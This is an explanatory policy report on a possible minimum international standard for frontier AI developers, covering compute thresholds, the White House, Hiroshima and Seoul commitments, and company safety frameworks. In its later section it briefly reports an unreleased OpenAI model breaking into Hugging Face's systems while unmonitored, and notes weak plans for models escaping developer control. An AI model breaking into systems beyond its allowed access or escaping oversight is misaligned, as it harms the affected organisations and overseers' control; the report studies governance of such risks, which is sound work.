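# What a minimum international standard for frontier AI developers could contain

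## What a minimum standard is and whom it would bind

A minimum international standard for frontier AI developers would be a short list of duties binding every company that trains the most capable AI models, wherever it is based. No such standard is in force. National laws, company pledges and government declarations, most of them written since 2023, overlap a good deal, and some governments, companies and researchers want to turn the overlap into a common minimum. The models are general-purpose, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data, and they can write, program and answer expert questions in many fields. The worry is that these broad abilities could also help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that a model might escape its developer's control.

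A minimum standard, or floor, is a set of duties that every covered developer must meet and that any country may exceed. It is therefore weaker than a uniform rule for all countries. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that rules can work together without a single regulatory model, because a rule's effect matters more than its form. One country could impose a duty by statute and another through a licence, and both would satisfy the same floor.

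A ceiling, by contrast, sets the most that anyone may require. The United States is debating whether a federal AI law should be a ceiling or a floor. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would displace the states' AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI rules up to June 2026. Under such a law, no state could demand more. ARI (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a federal floor instead. A company that met the federal rules would also be treated as meeting any state rule that is equally or less demanding, but states could still set stricter rules. A floor would therefore only partly satisfy a company that wants a single rulebook for all its markets.

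The case for a minimum standard starts from the fact that a developer can train a model in one country and serve users in a hundred others. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* compares this to merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns of a race to the bottom between regulators. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, likewise treats countries and companies as strategic players. A country that imposes lighter duties may attract developers, and companies subject to those duties may spend less on testing and release models sooner.

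This argument is weaker where a big market already has a law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the American state laws apply to any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use. A company that wants American customers therefore can't avoid these laws by moving its head office. The laws don't reach a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally or sells only elsewhere. Thieves could still steal that model, and it could cause harm outside the country that chose the lighter rules.

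### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers need something they can measure, and they have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. The laws count the total number of operations across all of training, not the speed of the machines. A company can calculate that total before training starts, which is much of the measure's appeal. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions. The reviewers must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it and whether outsiders can check.

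The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Act puts such models in the class with the heaviest duties, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A company may contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

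California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and only large ones must publish a safety framework. The New York State Legislature adopted the same two tests when it amended its law, replacing a definition that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as compute-based. The Illinois General Assembly wrote the same figures into its bill.

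A California Assembly committee first added a revenue test of $100 million to spare small startups, and a later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The $500 million figure is therefore not a measure of danger.

Mistral, a French company, illustrates the gap between the European and American compute thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, puts the company's Mistral Large 2 model at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and about a fifth of the American one. Because of this model, the EU presumes that Mistral belongs in its top class, while California, New York and Illinois do not count the company as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The estimate is rough. It rests partly on benchmark scores, and Epoch AI found that estimates made purely from such scores are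 off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the model either just under the European threshold or at 4.6 × 10^25, still well short of the American one. Mistral may also have trained a larger model since mid-2025, when the list ends.

Compute can be a misleading proxy for capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed American legislators in January 2025 with R1, a capable model that reportedly cost only about $6 million. CSIS recounts that New York's drafters added a clause on models distilled from larger ones, probably for that reason, and later removed it. No DeepSeek model is among the 33 that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP. The EU could still cover a DeepSeek model by designating it. The American states have no such power, though California's yearly review can include recommendations to the legislature for new definitions.

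### Where they are

Those 33 models come from twelve companies. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two are Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The drafters of the EU's code of practice meant it to cover 5 to 15 providers. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, see a mismatch between that range and the 33 models, but the number of companies is within it.

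Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a wider and older count of large models, shows much the same distribution by country. American companies made over half of the models and Chinese companies made a quarter, though the Chinese share was rising. The European Union and the United Kingdom followed with 45 and 41 models.

Far fewer models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS, using Epoch AI's figures of May 2026, counted three, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier list puts the OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, below the threshold at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and includes an Anthropic model above it as a speculative guess. Developers often do not publish what outsiders would need for a proper estimate, so the real number is probably higher. It will also grow, and Epoch AI extrapolated to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The choice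 of threshold is partly political, because a floor at 10^25 FLOP would cover Chinese, French and Saudi companies from the start, while a floor at 10^26 with a revenue test would, as far as outsiders can show, bind only American companies.

### The five candidate duties

Five duties recur in the proposals. A developer would publish a safety framework setting out which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and what it will then do. It would test each model for dangerous abilities before release, alone or with outsiders such as a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models, like the UK AI Security Institute). It would report serious incidents to an authority within a fixed time. It would protect its model weights from theft. It would also tell the public what each new model is for, what the tests found and what restrictions apply.

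Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Some companies publish their weights, and for them a duty to prevent theft makes sense only until release. The laws in California and New York therefore deal with unreleased weights.

Support for the five is uneven. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all of them included a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All except a proposal by Anthropic included security measures. Incident reporting appeared in most of the legislation but not consistently in the industry texts. The nine are hardly independent, though. Six are American state bills, one of which the governor of California vetoed, and CSIS notes that many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups worked on several of the texts, and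 that voices from the Global South were absent.

### How a floor could bind

A treaty is the most obvious instrument. States that ratify one take on duties to each other under international law, which they must then impose on their companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several treaty proposals as a response to initiatives that rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. But the two countries with nearly all the developers do not want a treaty. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry internationally when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential weights and training processes. The second objection is to verification, so a treaty that required only published documents would avoid it, but compliance would be much harder to check.

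Soft law consists of commitments that states or companies sign but no court enforces. It is quick to adopt, and companies can sign it directly, as 20 did with the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories are held to their commitments mainly by public pressure.

Countries can also pass matching laws without any agreement between them. American states have done this on a small scale, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that three similar statutes already amount to a de facto national standard. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls the process "reverse federalism" and proposes that Congress take over the result. California may designate a federal rule on incident reporting as equivalent to or stricter than its own, and a developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then counts as complying with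 California's. New York has the same clause. A similar clause could be useful between countries, but for now both states' clauses cover only federal law.

The last route is technical standards, detailed specifications that have no force until a law or a contract cites them. According to the copy of the EU AI Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, and until such a standard exists it may rely on a code of practice. Supporters of this route often cite finance, where the Financial Action Task Force writes standards against money laundering and the Basel Committee writes them on how much capital banks must hold, though neither can legislate. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* objects that these standards were never voluntary in practice,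 because a country that ignored the money-laundering standards faced blacklisting in the financial markets, and national banking regulators enforced the capital standards. An AI standard without comparable enforcement would be soft law.

### How to tell whether there is agreement

Claims of "consensus" are common in this field, and they can mean quite different things. Four signs help to sort them out:

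- whether an international text contains the duty;
- which states signed that text;
- where the duty is binding law;
- whether companies from different countries practise it.

Some of these signs often appear without the others. A text can have dozens of signatories and still miss most of the developers if the United States and China don't sign, because ten of the twelve companies above are based in those two countries. Companies can also adopt a practice before the law requires it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such risk management was still voluntary.

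A signature alone is weak evidence of compliance, partly because the texts are vague. Soder and Prović describe the Seoul commitments as high-level, with no specific guidance on implementation and no oversight mechanism, so it is hard to say when a company has broken them. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for its record on the Seoul commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. ARI campaigns for binding rules and has a strong reason to stress such failures, but the tracker's grades also suggest poor compliance. Governments have not obviously done better. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, but by July 2025 it had delayed its planned frontier AI bill, leaving its safety institute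 without enforcement powers.

Binding law is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on what it requires of a company. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to follow its own safety framework and up to $3 million for each later one, a larger penalty than any signatory at Seoul risked. But the developer writes the framework, and ARI complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. In both New York and California, a company may change a limit it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

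## 2023: the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

Most of the five duties began as promises that companies made to the Biden administration. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 companies are American except Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British.

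*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight promises the companies made. They would "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make them do harm, and would look in particular for hacking skills, autonomous behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. They would share information about dangerous abilities with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what each model can and can't do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

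Testing, protection of weights and transparency were therefore among the earliest commitments. The promise to share information was a distant precursor to incident reporting, but it had no deadline and no definition of an incident. There was no commitment to publish a safety framework.

The scope was also narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a signatory's next model if that model only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

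### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether the company reports its models' limitations, and another is whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

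The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%.

Scores varied more between promises than between most companies. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically, but the eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%, better than on any other promise. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

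A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well but not say how, since a detailed description could help someone steal them. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for finding flaws, where silence is harder to excuse because a reward won't attract many reports unless people know about it.

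The scores can also be too generous, because some promises are so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, got its point on protecting children for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A score also cannot show that a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did better because the commitments already suited the way they worked. Asking the companies has not settled the matter either. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories a year after the first signing, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on red-teaming and marking and much less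 on sharing information, but it relied only on the companies' brief answers.

### The Code's eleven actions

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary international code for developers that October. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the code for building on the July commitments and extending them beyond the United States. The code clearly draws on those commitments. Both texts mention bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws, and under both, developers should report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

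The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions:

| Action | What it asks of a developer | Candidate duty it anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, test for and reduce risks, with outside testers as well as its own | Testing before release |
| 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release | Incident reporting, in part |
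| 3 | Publish a transparency report for each significant new release | Transparency |
| 4 | Share information and report incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia | Incident reporting |
| 5 | Write, apply and disclose risk management policies | Published safety framework |
| 6 | Secure its systems, including weights, against intruders and insiders | Protection of model weights |
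| 7 | Mark AI-generated content so that users can recognise it | None |
| 8 | Put research on safety and social risks first | None |
| 9 | Build AI for the climate crisis, health and education | None |
| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and use them | None |
| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

Together, the first six actions touch on all five duties. Action 5 is the main addition to the White House list. It calls for policies that "identify, assess, prevent, and address risks", but it falls short of later safety frameworks because it does not call for capability thresholds or specify when a developer should stop. Action 4 does not specify an authority to receive reports.

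Later rules for frontier developers adopted less of the last five actions. California's SB 53 does not require these companies to mark content or work on global challenges. The EU AI Act does require marking, but under transparency rules that cover anyone who provides a system that generates such content, large or small. That broader scope is probably better, since a fake photograph from a modest image generator can deceive people just as well. Work on climate or health is a worthy aim, but it's hard to see how an inspector would check compliance.

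The Code comes close to setting a red line in a sentence before the list, which says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It does not define "substantial", which weakens the ban.

### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 called on companies to follow the Code, but companies do not sign it as they signed the White House commitments. The G7 also promised to develop monitoring tools, which led to a voluntary questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, 20 organisations in 10 countries took part in a pilot. The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

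The OECD published 25 reports that year. Respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, as well as NTT and Fujitsu of Japan (OECD, 2025). The reports vary considerably in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's at 23 pages and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, at 10.

A second version followed on 28 May 2026. It is simpler, partly to attract small firms, and has separate questions for companies that train models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to answer it, and the names listed by OECD (2026) include OpenAI, Mistral, India's Infosys, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. None of the three Chinese companies that have trained models above 10^25 FLOP is on the list. Organisations submitted 31 reports in the latest round, between June and September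 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, and reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will feed into the next analysis. The rise from 25 to 31 is little evidence about frontier developers, because the OECD had meanwhile opened reporting to a much wider range of organisations.

The answers mostly disclose which practices an organisation claims to have. The second version combines tick-boxes with free text, so some answers can be counted. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. A regulator can use this information to learn what is normal in the industry, and a small company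 can use it to learn what its larger competitors do, but it does not show whether the practices work.

Nobody routinely checks whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations attest that their own answers are accurate, and the OECD does not endorse the organisations it lists or certify that they follow the Code.

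The only sanction is that the OECD may remove an organisation from the list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report. But someone would first have to discover the problem, and the organisation's conduct is compared with its own report, so a company that candidly reported weak security could stay on the list.

### Could the Code be the base of a floor?

The best argument for the Code is the number of countries behind it. Japan launched a Friends Group for it in May 2024 with the support of 49 countries and regions, and Kenya, Nigeria, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined within the year. The group had 58 members in October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*, 2025). The most recent figures, for March 2026, are 66 members and 38 partner organisations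 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

Japan's leadership also helps, because a minimum standard developed from the Code would come from neither Brussels nor Washington, and Japan has worked to promote the Code in Asia. Under the group's plan for 2026, Japan and Singapore are mapping the Code against the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Thailand and Egypt are helping to lead other projects.

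Membership requires little, however. Friends support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process, and their voluntary action plan consists of workshops, studies, training and shared advice. The plan does not commit them to put the Code into law. China belongs to neither the G7, which wrote the Code, nor the OECD, which designed the questionnaire, so it had no part in drafting either document.

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compare the Code with the AI rules of each G7 member and find a high degree of compatibility. They argue that countries could cite the Code in their laws or copy its content, and that even if they do neither, it could influence private contracts and court decisions on liability. Japan has already written the principles behind the Code into its guidelines for business.

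The finding is weaker than it sounds. Habuka and Socol de la Osa had only one comprehensive AI statute to compare, the EU's. For the other members they relied on guidelines, policy papers, a Canadian bill and Biden's executive order; the bill has since lapsed and the order has been revoked. A text that requires little is also easily compatible with everything. Under the Code, different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to its actions, which suits a minimum standard but leaves open how little that standard may require.

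The main objection is that the wording is too loose for anyone to breach. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who want the Code to succeed, concede that its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. Much of the text is this vague. Under the Code, developers should devote attention to biological and cyber risks "as appropriate", share information with public authorities "as appropriate" and keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment". A company that told a trade association about a serious incident six months after it happened could plausibly claim to have followed action 4. It is also unclear which developers the Code covers, because it sets no compute threshold or other test for "the most advanced AI systems".

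The objection goes too far for action 3, which asks developers to publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" and suggests contents, including details of safety evaluations and red-teaming results. If a company releases its flagship model without such a report, anyone can see that it has not done what the Code asks. Action 1 also fairly clearly calls for testing before release, though outsiders may never learn that a company skipped it.

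The Code is therefore more useful as a set of agreed headings than as a standard. To turn it into a minimum standard, governments would have to add a test for who is covered, a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reports and an authority to receive them. The 66 members of the Friends Group have not had to agree on any of these.

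## May 2024: the Seoul commitments and the published safety framework

The third important text of these years was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came from an AI summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. The two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined by February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris.

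Eleven of the 20 signatories are American. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed at the start, and Nvidia and Magic, a start-up, signed later. Three are Chinese. Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) was among the first 16, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed in 2025. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The other two are Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France. No Chinese, Korean or Emirati company had signed the White House commitments.

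There are eight commitments in the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close a model is to them;
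3. explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company;
7. be open about how it carries out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
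8. explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in assessing its risks and its framework, if they play any.

Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit to show how it was meeting these commitments. The signatories also repeated most of the White House promises, including those on red-teaming, rewards for finding flaws and marking AI-generated content.

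The second and fourth commitments were new. Under the White House commitments, companies promised to look for dangerous abilities but did not commit to any particular action if they found them. The Hiroshima Code also set no point at which to stop. At Seoul, each company agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, to publish that decision, and not to proceed if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

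METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to follow this practice, and the number later rose to 20. Governments were less united. Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported a ministerial statement about developing shared risk thresholds, but the law firm Freshfields notes that China did not.

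### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a useful example because the company has also described how some of the steps went in practice. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists four revisions since then, up to version 3.4.

Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one of the risk domains in version 3.0. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use such a weapon, with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold covers help to stronger groups, such as teams backed by experts, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

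The company then has to find out whether a model has reached the lower threshold, which is the part of the scheme that has worked worst. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

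The trigger is therefore a judgement rather than a test score. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It activated the safeguards for this threshold, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in May 2025. Programs called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, watches for new methods of attack and protects the model's weights. Under version 3.0, it must keep these measures or replace them with equally strong ones.

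Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. No regulator or independent evaluator has a vote at any stage.

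### Who published one

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere, Naver and G42. Nvidia published after the Paris deadline. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are partial cases, since IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

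Records conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded Zhipu's framework as published. In July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework, which agrees with METR. The institute also found that Mistral still had no full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, had none either.

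Publication is more uneven among the largest developers. Of the twelve companies that Epoch AI credits with models above 10^25 FLOP, six have published a framework, and all six are American. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu signed the commitments but did not publish a framework, while ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco did not sign. The number of signatures is therefore a misleading measure of how far the practice has spread. Naver in Korea and G42 in the Emirates have written frameworks, but neither is among the twelve. The institute's reviewers suggest that Chinese companies mostly defer to their government's rules. If so, the missing frameworks don't prove that those companies ignore the risks, but outsiders have much less to read.

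### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework without keeping the Seoul promises. METR compared the 12 frameworks in December 2025. All described safeguards for released models, and 11 covered the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's has none of these last three elements. It deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes.

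Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies in more detail. The researchers work at SaferAI, a group that studies how to manage AI risks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each framework scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and vague wording such as "may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. One researcher first scored three of the headings and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

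Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as the researchers disclose.

The weakest heading overall was risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would measure that risk. No company scored 25% or more on defining its tolerance for risk, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count as either. Scores for finding previously unidentified kinds of risk were close to zero. Plans for a model that escapes its developer's control were often research directions rather than safeguards. Governance was also poor, but because few companies had adopted the good practices that existed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

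The study scores only what is in the frameworks, against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risks. A careful company whose framework lacks detail scores badly. The reverse problem is probably worse for a minimum standard, because a company could score well by describing a threshold that it has set far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect this.

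They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is not due to missing science. Companies also faced little legal pressure to do better at the time, because most such risk management was still voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report.

### The case for building a floor on the framework

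In spite of these scores, a published framework may be the best anchor for a minimum standard, meaning the duty that governments agree on first and attach the others to. One attraction is that governments don't have to agree on a threshold. They may disagree about how much help with a biological weapon is too much and still require every developer to write down its own answer. (Whether the answers should eventually be the same is a separate dispute.)

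The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are already fairly close. Anthropic focuses on people with basic technical training, OpenAI on "novice" actors with a relevant technical background, and Microsoft, at its "high" level, on people with a science education making a known weapon. But the baselines differ. OpenAI asks how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with having no generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions.

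Outsiders can also compare a framework with what the company does, and so notice omissions that would otherwise seem ordinary. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report.

A harder test came in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each risk domain, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached this level for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

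OpenAI had already paused some training. It added monitoring that uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. It also restricted the model's hacking abilities, though it conceded this would obstruct some legitimate cyberdefense work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

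Anyone could compare these steps with OpenAI's rule, and the steps were demanding enough to suggest that OpenAI took the rule seriously. But the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and outsiders could not tell whether these safeguards did. The framework may also not have been the main reason for the steps, since another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring that model.

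The remaining argument is that the other four duties fit naturally into a framework. A developer has to test a model to know whether it has reached a threshold. Protecting the weights is one of the safeguards, a serious incident is evidence that a safeguard has failed, and a model report lets the public see the results. OpenAI has already combined these duties in a document for regulators, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has chapters on risk assessment, security and model reporting, and a part on incidents that includes reporting them to outsiders. A government that wanted to add a duty to the minimum standard could require another chapter instead of negotiating a new instrument.

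### When a company lowers its own bar

One objection is that the companies decide what counts as intolerable and can change their minds, as xAI did. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking when it came out in July 2025. The final version, published the next month, no longer included them.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a better test, because Anthropic had the oldest framework and the highest score. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 contains no such general promise. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

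Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, until it has done the same. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and has not contained those risks.

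Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one developer may not make the world safer. It argues that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their influence and ability to do safety research on the best models. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic adds that its thresholds proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards in its earlier plans. It cites a report by the RAND think tank which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible".

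These reasons have some merit, but they were all foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

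It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the commitments it made at Seoul. The fourth commitment has no exception for careless competitors, so a promise that depends on how competitors behave seems to fall short of it. But the signatories also agreed that their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic did explain its change. So a company could apparently withdraw the most important promise in the text by publishing its reasons.

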